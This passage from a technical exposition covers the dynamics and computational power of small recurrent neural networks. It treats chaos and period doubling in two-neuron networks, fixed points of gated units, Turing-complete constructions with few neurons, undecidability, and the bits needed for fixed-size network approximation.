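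A logistic neuron can alternate only if w is below −4, and it can have two stable resting values only if w is above 4. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so when w is between −4 and 4, every step shrinks the distance between two states. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper bound, so it can also grow without limit.

### What a second neuron adds

With two neurons, the state is a point in the plane, so it can circle. For example, the weights of two tanh neurons can rotate the state about the origin by an angle α and increase its distance from the origin by a tenth at each step. Near the origin, tanh barely changes the values, so the state spirals outwards. Further out, tanh shrinks them more, until the shrinking offsets the increase and the state keeps circling at a roughly constant distance.

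If α is a quarter turn, the state repeats every four steps. For most angles, it never returns exactly to an earlier position and gradually fills in a closed curve. This motion, called quasi-periodic, isn't chaotic, because two nearby states stay about equally far apart as they circle.

Two neurons can also be chaotic, as the tent network shows, but only because they update in separate steps. Networks can also change continuously, like a circuit or a simple model of a nervous system. Beer (1995), in *On the Dynamics of Small Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined elementary analysis with numerical studies of such networks, working up from one neuron. Their standard equation is

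τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + wᵢ₁σ(y₁ + θ₁) + … + wᵢₙσ(yₙ + θₙ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the state of neuron i, τᵢ sets how slowly it reacts, θᵢ is its bias and Iᵢ is an outside input.

In continuous time, one neuron can't even alternate. Its state moves along a line, and the equation sets a single direction of motion at each value. The state can't turn back, because it would then have to pass through the same values in the opposite direction.

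Two neurons can oscillate, but a theorem of Henri Poincaré and Ivar Bendixson rules out chaos. A trajectory in the plane can't cross itself, since the crossing point would have two different futures. Suppose the trajectory comes back close to a point it has already passed. The lap it has just completed and a short line across the gap form a closed curve. The trajectory can't cross the lap, and it can cross the line in only one direction, so successive laps either all move inward or all move outward. Laps ordered in this way can only approach a loop or a set that contains a resting point, neither of which is chaotic.

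With three neurons, a trajectory can pass over or under its earlier path, so chaos becomes possible. In discrete time, the earlier path doesn't confine the state even in one dimension, because the state jumps from place to place.

The continuous equations can imitate any smooth dynamical system if there are enough neurons. In *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Beer (2021) argues that theoretical neuroscience needs general theories of neural circuits to get beyond isolated special cases. He maps where in parameter space one type of behaviour changes to another.

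### An inhibitory and an excitatory neuron

Wang (1991), in *Period-Doublings to Chaos in a Simple Neural Network*, proved that two logistic neurons can behave chaotically without biases, inputs or delays. Researchers had already simulated chaos in neural networks, but mostly in networks with outside inputs or time delays. Wang's result contradicted S. Renals and R. Rohwer, who had concluded from a limited set of simulations that networks of two or three neurons do not behave in complex ways for any parameters.

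His main example is

x ← σ(μ(−5x + 5y))

y ← σ(μ(−25x + 25y))

where σ is the logistic function. Neuron x is inhibitory, meaning that it sends out only negative weights, and neuron y is excitatory. The number μ, called the gain, is the only quantity that varies. Raising it makes both neurons respond more steeply. It has the same effect as multiplying all four weights by μ, so the gain measures how strong the connections are.

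Both neurons respond to the difference D = y − x, one with a factor of 5 and the other with a factor of 25. The next difference therefore depends only on the current one:

D ← σ(25μD) − σ(5μD)

The network has two neurons, but after the first step its behavior depends on only one number, D. If D is positive, it stays positive, and negative values behave as a mirror image, so it is enough to follow the positive ones.

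The rule's graph is a single hump. It starts at 0, because both terms are 1/2 when D = 0. It rises because the neuron with the larger factor saturates first, then falls back towards 0 as the other neuron saturates too. The peak height is 0.307 at every gain. Raising the gain only narrows the hump, which moves the peak closer to D = 0 and makes the slopes steeper.

### Orbits at different gains

The long-run behaviour of D can be calculated directly from the rule:

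| Gain μ | Values of D in the long run | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.234 | −0.18 |
| 2 | 0.048, 0.299 | −0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0.025, 0.241, 0.052, 0.306 | −0.25 |
| 4 | no repetition, always between 0.002 and 0.307 | about 0.4 |

The last column gives the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast small errors grow. If D is slightly wrong, one step multiplies the error by the slope of the hump at D. The exponent is the long-run average of the natural logarithm of that slope's absolute value. At μ = 2, the slopes at the two values of D are about 1.47 and −0.46. Together they multiply the size of an error by about 0.67 every two steps, so the exponent is half the logarithm of 0.67, or −0.20.

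A negative exponent means that errors die out, and a positive exponent means that they grow exponentially. Quasi-periodic motion has an exponent of zero. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) uses a positive exponent as a necessary condition for chaos. It isn't sufficient, since the rule h ← 2h has a positive exponent but h just grows without bound.

At μ = 4, starting from x = 0.35 and y = 0.55, the first ten steps are:

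| Step | D | Slope there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | −0.35 |
| 1 | 0.0180 | 7.34 |
| 2 | 0.2690 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 18.74 |
| 4 | 0.0898 | −2.43 |
| 5 | 0.1423 | −1.04 |
| 6 | 0.0549 | −3.34 |
| 7 | 0.2460 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.0072 | 17.01 |
| 9 | 0.1374 | −1.13 |

Some steps shrink an error and others magnify it, but the ten slopes multiply to about 100, so an error of one millionth at the start grows to about one ten-thousandth by step 10. Over 80 steps, the exponent is about 0.4, which means that errors grow by roughly half per step on average.

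### Period doubling

At a gain of about 1.25, D changes from settling at one resting value to alternating between two values. At lower gains, once the hump's peak has moved past the resting value, the slope at the resting value lies between −1 and 0, so D overshoots that value at each step, but by less each time. When the slope drops below −1, the overshoot grows until the bend of the hump limits it, and D ends up alternating between the two values.

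The same thing then happens to the values at every second step. At a gain of about 2.19 the pair becomes unstable and splits into four, and at about 2.50 the four split into eight, a process called period doubling. The first two gaps between the gains at which successive splits occur are 0.94 and 0.31. Later gaps shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669, so infinitely many doublings occur before the gain reaches about 2.6. Mitchell Feigenbaum discovered the number 4.669, which is the same for a wide class of smooth one-hump rules.

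Beyond the last doubling, the network is chaotic at some gains and settles into regular cycles over other ranges of gain. The periods of the stable cycles appear in Sharkovsky's order read backwards, ending with 3. Wang plotted the network's states at four gains and found that those at 3.25, 3.75 and 4 lie on pieces of curves, which he identifies as essentially one-dimensional strange attractors. At 3.5 the network settles into a regular cycle again.

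### The proof

Simulations alone cannot establish this pattern, because a very long cycle looks much like chaos. Wang therefore proved that the rule for D belongs to a class of one-hump rules that mathematicians already understood. His theorem covers any two positive factors p and q with q at least twice p, including 5 and 25.

The class has a technical condition on top of the single hump. The Schwarzian derivative of a function f, defined as

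f‴/f′ − (3/2)(f″/f′)²

must be negative wherever f′ isn't zero. A one-hump rule with this property has at most one stable cycle, so at each gain there is at most one regular pattern for D to settle into.

To check the condition, Wang writes E for e^(μpD). The rule becomes

D ← 1/(1 + E) − 1/(1 + E^(q/p))

and is now one function applied after another. If both have a negative Schwarzian derivative, so does their combination. For the exponential it is −(μp)²/2, which is negative. For the second function it comes down to a long polynomial, and the requirement that q be at least twice p makes every group of its terms positive. This requirement may only be a convenience of the proof, because Wang's numerical calculations suggest that ratios between 1 and 2 work too.

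The rest of the proof shows that varying the gain covers the whole range of behaviour. As the gain goes to 0, the hump flattens out and D goes to 0. As the gain goes to infinity, the value that follows the peak also goes to 0, because the hump is squeezed towards the left while its peak stays at the same height. Any family of such rules that runs between these extremes must pass through the full series of doublings and have gains at which it is chaotic. At some of those gains, a continuous relabelling of the states turns the rule into a tent map.

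The theorem does not identify every chaotic gain. The claim that the network is chaotic at exactly 4 rests on calculation.

The reduction to one number works only if both neurons respond to exactly the same difference. When Wang changed two of the weights slightly, from 5 to 5.1 and from −25 to −24.9, the reduction no longer held, but his simulations showed a similar series of doublings. He concluded that randomly chosen weights have a positive probability of producing chaos.

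Symmetric weights also rule out chaos. If the weight from x to y equals the weight from y to x, the network can only settle or alternate between two states, according to an earlier result by C. M. Marcus and R. M. Westervelt. Networks designed to store memories as resting states often have this symmetry.

### Where two neurons can come to rest

The resting states of a two-neuron network are easier to study than its trajectories. Tino, Horne and Giles (1995), in *Fixed Points in Two-Neuron Discrete Time Recurrent Networks*, analysed the general case with logistic neurons:

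x ← σ(ax + by + t₁)

y ← σ(cx + dy + t₂)

For x to stay the same, y must equal (ln(x/(1 − x)) − ax − t₁)/b. This is a curve in the plane, and the second equation gives another. The resting states, or fixed points, are where the two curves cross.

The logarithm's slope is at least 4, so the first curve can bend back on itself only if a is greater than 4. The same threshold applies to a single neuron having two stable resting values. If both curves bend back, they can cross as many as nine times.

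Tino and colleagues name four kinds of neuron by the signs of their outgoing weights. A greedy neuron excites itself and inhibits the other, while an altruistic neuron inhibits itself and excites the other. An enthusiastic neuron excites both, and a depressed neuron inhibits both. Without outside input, a network of one greedy and one altruistic neuron has a single fixed point, at which the greedy neuron is active and the altruistic one is not. A network of two greedy neurons can have several fixed points, including one where the first neuron dominates and one where the second does.

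As the self-connections grow stronger, one curve bends further until it touches the other, and two new crossings appear. One is stable and the other is a saddle, which attracts states along some directions and repels them along others. Mathematicians call this a saddle-node bifurcation. The journal version, *Attractive Periodic Sets in Discrete-Time Recurrent Networks* (2001), proves that new stable points arise this way when both neurons excite themselves and either excite or inhibit each other.

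If the neurons influence each other with the same sign, the analysis also limits where the stable fixed points can be. Each one lies within 0.21 of a corner of the square of possible states when the self-connections have strength 8, and within 0.075 when they have strength 20. Strong self-connections thus make continuous neurons behave almost like on-off switches. Training usually starts with small weights, which give only one stable state, so a network that has to store which of several situations it is in must go through such bifurcations during training.

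We can infer little from fixed points about what happens away from them. In these terms, the chaotic network pairs a depressed neuron with an enthusiastic one. It has three fixed points at both gain 1 and gain 4, but two of them are stable at gain 1 and none at gain 4.

### Two gated units

Practical recurrent networks often use more elaborate units, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) unit and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). Both contain gates, which are logistic neurons whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 and multiply other signals. A gate can hold a value almost unchanged or let it fade. Each LSTM unit computes four weighted sums and each GRU three, so by the usual count a network with two LSTM units has eight neurons and one with two GRUs has six.

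Laurent and von Brecht (2016) show in *A recurrent neural network without chaos* that two units of either kind can be chaotic without any input. They drew the sixteen weights of a two-unit LSTM at random, rounded them to whole numbers and set the biases to zero. The network's states settled onto a strange attractor, which showed similar structure at each successive magnification. Two trajectories that began 10⁻⁷ apart stayed close for about 50 steps and then separated. After 200 steps, 100,000 trajectories that began within 10⁻⁷ of one point had spread over essentially the whole attractor.

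Chaos also appeared in a trained model, an LSTM with 228 units that predicts the next word in newspaper text. Two nearby trajectories diverged when the input was set to zero, but two that started far apart came together after about 70 steps when the input was real text. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020), feeding random noise into LSTM networks likewise reduced chaos. Chaos without input is therefore poor evidence that a network is chaotic in normal use.

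Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, catalogued what one and two GRUs can do in continuous time. They proved that one unit has at most three fixed points, two of which can be stable, so it can store one bit. For two units, they found 36 arrangements with more than one fixed point. The largest has eleven fixed points, five of them stable.

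Two units can also oscillate. In one example the gates are constant, and apart from its speed the system is

dh/dt = −h + tanh(1.5Rh)

where R turns the state by an angle α. The first term pulls the state towards the origin with strength 1, and the second pushes it outwards with strength 1.5 cos α. When α is below about 48 degrees the push wins, and the state moves onto a stable loop.

Jordan and colleagues found their cases by hand, so their catalogue may be incomplete. They never saw a ring of resting states. When they trained a network of two GRUs to imitate such a ring, it failed, though larger networks came closer.

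They treat an ordinary GRU, which updates in steps, as an approximation to the continuous system. The chaotic two-unit GRU of Laurent and von Brecht is an exception, because its steps are too large to follow any smooth path. No such catalogue can include it, since a continuous system with only two dimensions cannot be chaotic.

### What chaos hides

Chaos does limit one kind of understanding, the ability to predict the network's state far ahead. With an exponent of 0.4, an error of 10⁻⁷ in D grows to 0.1 in about 35 steps, and after that a forecast is little better than a guess within the possible range. Each additional correct digit in the starting state extends the forecast by only about six steps. Even someone who knows the rule perfectly needs an extremely precise starting value and an equally precise calculation to predict what the network will do at step 1,000.

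Other facts about this network remain exact. Since x and y respond to D with factors of 5 and 25, every state after the first step lies on the curve where y/(1 − y) is the fifth power of x/(1 − x), at every gain. The height of the peak and the value that follows it give the range of D, and the theorem shows how the regular cycles break down.

Averages can be stable too. At gain 4, D averages about 0.11 over 80 steps, although single values range from nearly 0 to 0.307. For the tent network, we can work out the long-run average without simulation. Each step keeps a uniform distribution of values uniform, so from almost every starting point the value averages 1/2 over time and is above 0.9 a tenth of the time. The tent network is easier to describe even though it is more chaotic, with an exponent of exactly ln 2 (about 0.69), higher than at gain 4. Sensitivity to the starting state therefore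 doesn't rule out the kind of explanation ARC wants.

Laurent and von Brecht nevertheless describe chaotic dynamics as uninterpretable and propose a gated network that cannot be chaotic. Each of its units computes

h ← θ tanh(h) + η tanh(input)

where the gates θ and η lie between 0 and 1. The first term is always smaller in size than h, so without input every unit fades to zero. Any activity must therefore come from something the network has recently read.

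On newspaper text, this network did almost as well as an LSTM of the same size. With 5 million parameters, its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, was 106.3, compared with 105.1 for the LSTM. With 50 million, it was 72.2, compared with 71.8. Chaos therefore doesn't seem to be what makes LSTMs good at this task. Being able to trace the network's activity back to recent input is an advantage, but it doesn't show which features of the text the millions of weights respond to, or why.

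Checking only a network's answers can also be misleading when its behaviour is regular. Jordan and colleagues trained a network of two GRUs to read ten numbers, the last seven of which were noise, and report whether the first three were 1 or −1. With moderate noise, the trained network had two stable fixed points, one for each answer. With stronger noise, it had a stable loop instead, and its answer depended on where the state was on the loop after the tenth number. Both networks made almost no errors on ten-number test sequences. Jordan and colleagues expect only the first to keep working on longer sequences, because the second network's state would continue round the loop and its answer would change.

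## Running arbitrary programs on a handful of neurons

Each step of the tent map removes the first binary digit of the state. A network that can also put digits back can use its state as a memory, and with unlimited precision this memory never fills up. A recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons can then run any computer program.

The proof relies on the Turing machine, a model of a computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head positioned over one cell. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move one cell, and the next state. A Turing machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can, given enough time.

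### A stack in one number

*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) splits the tape in two at the head. The cells to the left form one stack, and the head's cell and everything to its right form another. A stack is a list that changes only at the top, where a program can add a symbol (push) or remove one (pop). When the head moves one cell to the right, the top symbol of the right-hand stack moves to the top of the left-hand one.

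One number q stores a whole stack. A symbol w, which is 0 or 1, contributes (2w + 1)/4ⁱ if it is the i-th from the top:

q = (2w₁ + 1)/4 + (2w₂ + 1)/4² + (2w₃ + 1)/4³ + …

This encoding represents a stack as a base-4 fraction, with each 0 written as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125, and an empty stack is 0.

The neurons use a clipped activation function σ, which returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1 and the input itself in between. Two ReLU neurons can replace it, since σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1). Each stack operation is then one weighted sum followed by clipping:

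| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol t | σ(4q − 2) | σ(1.25) = 1 |
| Test for an empty stack (0 if empty) | σ(4q) | σ(3.25) = 1 |
| Pop | σ(4q − 2t − 1) | σ(0.25) = 0.25 |
| Push 0 | σ(q/4 + 1/4) | 0.453125 |
| Push 1 | σ(q/4 + 3/4) | 0.953125 |

Popping leaves 0.25, which encodes a stack holding a single 0. Reading this stack gives σ(−1) = 0, and popping it gives 0, which encodes the empty stack.

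To move the head two cells to the right, the network pops 1 and then 0 from this stack and pushes them onto the other. If the other stack starts empty, the two numbers go from 0.8125 and 0 to 0.25 and 0.75, and then to 0 and 0.4375, which is the code for the stack 0, 1.

Ordinary binary digits would not work. A stack holding only a 1 and a stack holding a 1 above a 0 would both be encoded as 0.5, and a stack with a 0 above a long run of 1s would be encoded as almost 0.5. To distinguish this last stack from the first, the activation function would have to jump. With the base-4 digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top is encoded between 1/4 and 1/2, and one with 1 on top is at least 3/4, so the activation function can rise from 0 to 1 in the gap between them.

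### Choosing an operation without multiplying

A program has to pop a stack in some situations and leave it alone in others. One way to choose is to multiply each possible result by 1 or 0 and add them up, but an ordinary neuron cannot multiply two signals. Jordan Pollack, who had designed an earlier universal network with multiplications, conjectured that the multiplications were necessary.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved him wrong by using large negative inputs to switch neurons off. Let c be 1 if the network should pop the stack and 0 if it should leave it alone. The update is

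q ← σ(σ(4q − 2t + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c))

For the stack 1, 0 with c = 1, the first inner neuron returns 0.25, and the second receives −0.1875 and returns 0, so the stack's value becomes 0.25. With c = 0, the first neuron receives −2.75 and returns 0, and the second returns 0.8125, so the stack keeps its value of 0.8125.

Other neurons hold the machine's internal state and look up the next rule. The network takes four steps to simulate each step of the machine. One neuron stays at 0 until the machine halts, then becomes 1. When it becomes 1, another neuron holds the encoded result.

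This recipe turns any Turing machine into a network, so different programs could need networks of different sizes. But some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can simulate any other machine from a description on their tape. A network that simulates a universal machine can run every program with the same weights, because the program is part of the network's starting state.

Siegelmann and Sontag began with a universal machine by Marvin Minsky that has seven internal states and four symbols. Converting it to two stacks with two symbols raised the number of control states to 84, and their formula, 12s + 50 neurons for s states, gives 1,058 neurons. Of these, 765 look up rules. There are nine for each value of the control state, because each of the two stacks can be empty, have a 0 on top or have a 1 on top, which makes nine combinations. Two numbers store the whole tape, however long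 it gets, so the network's size depends mostly on its rule table and not at all on the length of the program it runs.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents a package that takes a Turing machine's rules and computes, without training, the weights of a network that simulates the machine.

### From 886 neurons to nine

The first version, in Siegelmann and Sontag's *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), had fewer than 100,000 neurons. Their 1995 journal paper reduced the count from an earlier 1,058 to 886. That network also works in real time, taking one step for each step of the machine it simulates.

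Siegelmann and Margenstern (1999), in *Nine switch-affine neurons suffice for Turing universality*, report two further reductions in the number of neurons, to 96 by Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems* (1994) and to 25 by Piotr Indyk in 1995. *Turing Computation with Recurrent Artificial Neural Networks* (2015) simulates Minsky's machine in real time with 259 neurons. All three networks use ordinary neurons, which apply a fixed function to a weighted sum of their inputs.

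The clipped function makes this easier than a smooth one would, because it returns exactly 0 or 1 over long ranges of input. A smooth sigmoid never quite reaches its extremes, so every neuron's output is slightly off, and these errors spread through the network. Kilian and Siegelmann (1996) nevertheless proved, in *The Dynamic Universality of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, that some fixed-size network of smooth sigmoidal neurons can run any program.

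They store numbers in the timing of alarm clocks instead of in stacks. A clock that rings n ticks after a reference clock stores n, and delaying it by one tick adds 1. Between alarms, the control neurons store no information and return to a resting state, which keeps their errors from corrupting the stored numbers.

Each clock consists of two counters that count up and down in turn. A counter with value v is a neuron whose output is close to 1/Bᵛ for some constant B greater than 2, so counting up divides the output by B and counting down multiplies it by B. (Two units can also learn to count through ordinary training.) One neuron's output rises above 3/4 if the program halts and otherwise stays below 1/4. The simulation is extremely slow because the number of network steps can grow exponentially with the number of program steps.

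Unlike ordinary neurons, Siegelmann and Margenstern's nine neurons can multiply their inputs, as long as at most one factor in each product is anything other than 0 or 1. Each product then works as a switch, because the factors that are 0 or 1 either leave the remaining factor unchanged or make the product 0. A single neuron can therefore contain a list of if-then rules that would otherwise take many neurons.

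Their network simulates a tag system, which is simpler than a Turing machine but can still imitate one. A tag system reads the first letter of a word, deletes the first two letters and appends the letters its rules assign to the one it read. Suppose the rule for b is to append bc, and the system stops when the first letter is c. The word bbb becomes bbc and then cbc, and the system stops.

The first neuron holds the word as a base-4 number, with b written as 113, so that bbb is 0.113113113. The second holds the rules as a base-6 number. The third tracks the word's length, so that new letters go in the right place. The other six neurons hold only 0 or 1 and control the sequence of operations. Siegelmann and Margenstern warn that tag systems are much slower than Turing machines.

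Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy of Second Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, claim that eleven neurons are enough to run any program if the weights can multiply pairs of signals. They get eleven by taking a universal machine with four symbols and six states and adding one more neuron. But in their equations, every neuron also has an index for its position on the tape. The eleven neurons seem to represent a single cell, so the whole network would grow with the tape.

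| Construction | Neurons | What counts as a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag, 1995 | 886 | Clipped weighted sum |
| Koiran and colleagues, 1994 | 96 | Function of a weighted sum |
| Indyk, 1995 | 25 | Function of a weighted sum |
| Kilian and Siegelmann, 1996 | Fixed, number not given | Smooth sigmoid of a weighted sum |
| Siegelmann and Margenstern, 1999 | 9 | Clipped sum of products, at most one factor per product other than 0 or 1 |
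| Mali and colleagues, 2023 | 11, apparently per tape cell | Sigmoid of a sum of products |

### Two numbers are not two neurons

Koiran and colleagues also proved that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map of the plane can simulate any Turing machine. Such a map turns a pair of numbers into a new pair, using a different linear formula in each region of the plane. They needed more complicated maps to do the same with a single number.

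Two numbers are enough because one of them can hold the internal state as well as half of the tape. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) store the internal state in the first few base-4 digits of the second number, followed by the right-hand stack. The leading digits of the two numbers then determine which rule applies. Once the rule is known, pushing, popping and replacing the leading digits are all linear, so each rule gives a linear formula that is valid in its own region.

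Computing the map normally takes many more than two neurons, even though it acts on just a pair of numbers. Two ReLU neurons in one layer divide the plane into at most four regions. A universal machine by Yurii Rogozhin with five states and five symbols has up to 25 combinations of the two, and each may need its own formula.

Bournez and colleagues compute one step of the machine with ReLU layers of three neurons each. The number of layers grows at most polynomially with the machine's size, and the total number of neurons is three times the number of layers. The third neuron returns to 0 between steps, so only two numbers carry information from one step to the next. It is unclear whether anything similar is possible with two neurons per layer.

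### No procedure for every case

Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program P that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. If it does, P runs forever, and if it doesn't, P stops. Given its own text, P would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction.

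The same limit applies to recurrent networks. For any program and input, Siegelmann and Sontag's recipe gives a network and a starting state from which a certain neuron becomes 1 if and only if the program stops. The program can be written to empty both stacks before it stops, so that the network ends in a state known in advance. A procedure that could tell, for every network and starting state, whether the network ever reaches a given state would therefore solve Turing's problem, so no such procedure exists.

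A universal network uses the same weights for every program, so even with those weights fixed, no procedure gives the right answer for every starting state.

Other questions about long-run behaviour are also undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag show that no general procedure can determine whether a network of clipped neurons ever comes to rest. In *The topological entropy of iterated piecewise affine maps is uncomputable*, Koiran (2001) proves that no algorithm can compute topological entropy for every continuous piecewise-linear map of four numbers. Topological entropy measures how fast the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with time. For the tent map it is ln 2, because the number of pieces doubles with each repetition.

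The question is decidable with step neurons. A network of N step neurons has at most 2ᴺ states, so it must start repeating itself within that many steps, and running it for that long gives the answer.

### What remains possible for a particular network

Undecidability means that no single method works for all cases, but any particular network may still be easy to analyse. For example, the tent network is chaotic, but we can work out whether it ever reaches 0.7 when it starts at 0.3. The value goes to 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and then back to 0.8, so it alternates between 0.8 and 0.4 forever and never reaches 0.7. The same method works for every starting value that is a fraction, because the tent map never increases the denominator. Only finitely many values are therefore possible, and one must eventually repeat.

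Some whole classes of networks are also easy to analyse. Without input, every unit in Laurent and von Brecht's chaos-free network fades to zero, however many units there are. Bournez and colleagues point out that their construction depends on increasing the distance between states, since moving along the tape multiplies a number by four. They believe that networks that never do this are easier to analyse, but they have not proved it. Noise also removes the ability to run arbitrary programs.

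The argument also requires unlimited running time. If a network stops after a fixed number of steps, a computer can in principle check everything it might do. Ten ReLU neurons that each act once have at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of active and inactive neurons, and each combination gives a linear formula that is easy to check. For sixteen neurons over ten steps, the limit is 2¹⁶⁰, far too many to check one by one.

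Bournez and colleagues measure how the difficulty grows with the running time. They consider ReLU networks with four neurons per layer that run repeatedly, and ask whether any starting state in one box leads to a state in another box within T steps. Most points in the starting box don't encode a tape. The fourth neuron flags them by turning positive, and staying positive, as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit.

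| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T of about the same size as the problem's description | NP-complete: someone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is always fast |
| T written in digits, so possibly exponentially larger | NEXP-complete: no method takes only polynomial time in every case |
| No limit | Undecidable |

The question is NP-complete even if the network runs only once, because its number of layers can grow. With one neuron per layer, it can be answered in polynomial time, and the case of two neurons per layer is open. Narrow layers therefore don't guarantee that a network is easy to check.

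None of these results concerns trained networks. The constructions show that weights exist for which the long-run question is hard, but not how often training finds them. Kilian and Siegelmann note that particular sigmoidal networks have a well-specified limit on their running time, although no computable limit applies to all of them.

For some particular networks, though, the question is as hard as a famous mathematical problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can check the even numbers in turn and stop at the first exception. A network that runs this program has a neuron that becomes 1 if and only if the conjecture is false. The designer would know what every weight is for, but would have to settle the conjecture to find out whether that neuron ever becomes 1.

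## The cost in precision, and what noise removes

The networks that run arbitrary programs store their tape in numbers with unlimited digits. Boué's formula and the fixed-size approximators likewise need parameters with as many digits as the target requires. Computers normally use the same number of digits for every number, which limits how many different functions a network can compute.

### Counting functions

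If a network's parameters are stored in a total of b bits, they have at most 2ᵇ possible settings. With a fixed architecture and activation function, the network can therefore compute at most 2ᵇ different functions, no matter how many neurons it has or how strange the activation function is.

The count also limits the VC dimension, because labelling m points in every possible way takes 2ᵐ different functions. The sine rule has infinite VC dimension, but with a 64-bit weight its VC dimension is at most 64.

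The usual 64-bit format, called double precision, has one bit for the sign, 11 for an exponent that places the binary point and 52 for the digits. Nearly every number also begins with a 1 that the format doesn't store, so it has 53 significant binary digits. At 8 bits per sample, one such number can hold six of Boué's samples, so his 95 share prices would need sixteen.

If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, the parameter count limits how much a network can store. At 32 bits per parameter, ARC's 432-parameter network takes up less than two kilobytes and its ten-parameter network takes up 40 bytes. Neither could hold a large data set, but 40 bytes still allow about 2 × 10⁹⁶ different parameter settings.

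### How many bits an accuracy needs

Cheng and colleagues work out how many bits a fixed-size network needs to approximate every function in a certain class. The functions have d inputs between 0 and 1, their values never exceed a fixed bound in size, and they satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ λ · (distance from x to y)^α

where the distance is the largest difference in any one input. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the Hölder smoothness. With α = 1 the condition limits the steepness to λ, while α = 1/2 also allows a function to rise as sharply as √x does at 0.

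A small example shows why an accurate approximation can need many bits. With two inputs, α = 1, λ = π and a tolerance of 1/128, the square can be divided into 201 × 201 cells, each with a pyramid pointing up or down. The steepness limit allows pyramids slightly more than 1/128 high. Two surfaces that differ in even one cell are therefore more than 2/128 apart at that cell's centre, so no single function is within 1/128 of both. There are 2⁴⁰⁴⁰¹ of these surfaces, and each needs its own setting of the parameters, so some settings need more than 40,000 bits.

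For a general tolerance ε, the cells must have sides proportional to ε^(1/α), so the number of cells and the number of bits both grow like ε^(−d/α). When d = 2, halving the error multiplies the bits by 4 if α = 1 and by 16 if α = 1/2. Cheng and colleagues derive the same lower bound from a 1959 estimate by Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov, and it holds for every fixed architecture and every activation function. Shen, Yang and Zhang had called the growing parameters of fixed-size networks a curse of memory, and the bound shows that no construction can avoid it.

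Networks that grow as the required accuracy increases also need this memory. According to Cheng and colleagues, shallow ReLU networks usually have about ε^(−d/α) short parameters, while very deep ones can have about ε^(−d/(2α)) parameters of about ε^(−d/(2α)) bits each. With two inputs (d = 2), α = 1 and ε = 1/128, this means 16,384 short parameters or 128 parameters of 128 bits, ignoring constants. A fixed-size network stores nearly all of this information in one number.

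### Storing differences instead of heights

The networks that store a surface as the digits of an integer need slightly more bits than the minimum. Each digit stores the height of one cell. A finer tolerance requires more digits and more possible values for each digit, which adds a factor of log(1/ε) to the bit complexity.

Cheng and colleagues remove the factor by storing the differences in height between neighbouring cells. Their grid is fine enough that these differences never exceed two steps. Each difference is therefore −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so it takes one base-5 digit to store at any tolerance.

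Suppose four cells in a row have heights 3, 5, 6 and 4. The differences are 2, 1 and −2. Adding 2 to each gives the digits 4, 3 and 0, and with the first in the lowest place the stored integer is

4 + 3 × 5 + 0 × 25 = 19

Storing the heights in base 8 would give 2,475. The third height is the 3 stored in the output bias plus the first two differences, which gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. On a surface, a specially designed activation function adds up the differences along a path of neighbouring cells between each cell and one corner. The network still has only d + 1 neurons, and its bit complexity grows like ε^(−d/α), the slowest growth possible.

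Bit complexity has an exact definition here. A whole number counts as its length in binary, and a fraction counts as the lengths of its numerator and denominator plus one bit for the sign. So −3/8 has 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 bits. The total covers all nonzero weights and biases, but one integer accounts for almost all of it. For the surface ½ sin(πx₁) cos(πx₂), that integer has the following number of binary digits:

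| Tolerance | Cells | Digit catalogue, 3 neurons | Floor-exponential, 5 neurons | Differences, 3 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 196 | 1,497 | 782 | 462 |
| 1/8 | 2,704 | 30,834 | 16,222 | 6,289 |
| 1/32 | 41,209 | 631,770 | 329,670 | 95,699 |
| 1/128 | 649,636 | 12,544,008 | 6,496,358 | 1,508,426 |

From 1/32 to 1/128, the number of cells and the values in the last column both grow about sixteenfold, while the digit catalogue grows twentyfold. At 1/128, the difference network uses about 37 times as many bits as the pyramids require, but the two bit counts grow at the same rate.

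Double precision has far too few bits for these integers, so Cheng and colleagues tested their networks in exact arithmetic. The largest integer, for a function of three inputs at a tolerance of 1/16, had about 41.9 million binary digits. On the surface in the table, the largest error they found at a tolerance of 1/128 (about 0.0078) was 0.0056. The difference network took 34 milliseconds to build, compared with four hours for the digit catalogue, and 23 milliseconds to evaluate at one point.

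The optimality applies only to the hardest functions in the class. The surface in the table has a one-line formula, but its network uses 1.5 million bits. A constant surface on the same grid would need almost as many, because the integer must first reach the part of the activation function used for that grid. Functions with more than one derivative need fewer bits in principle, but nobody knows whether a fixed-size network can achieve this.

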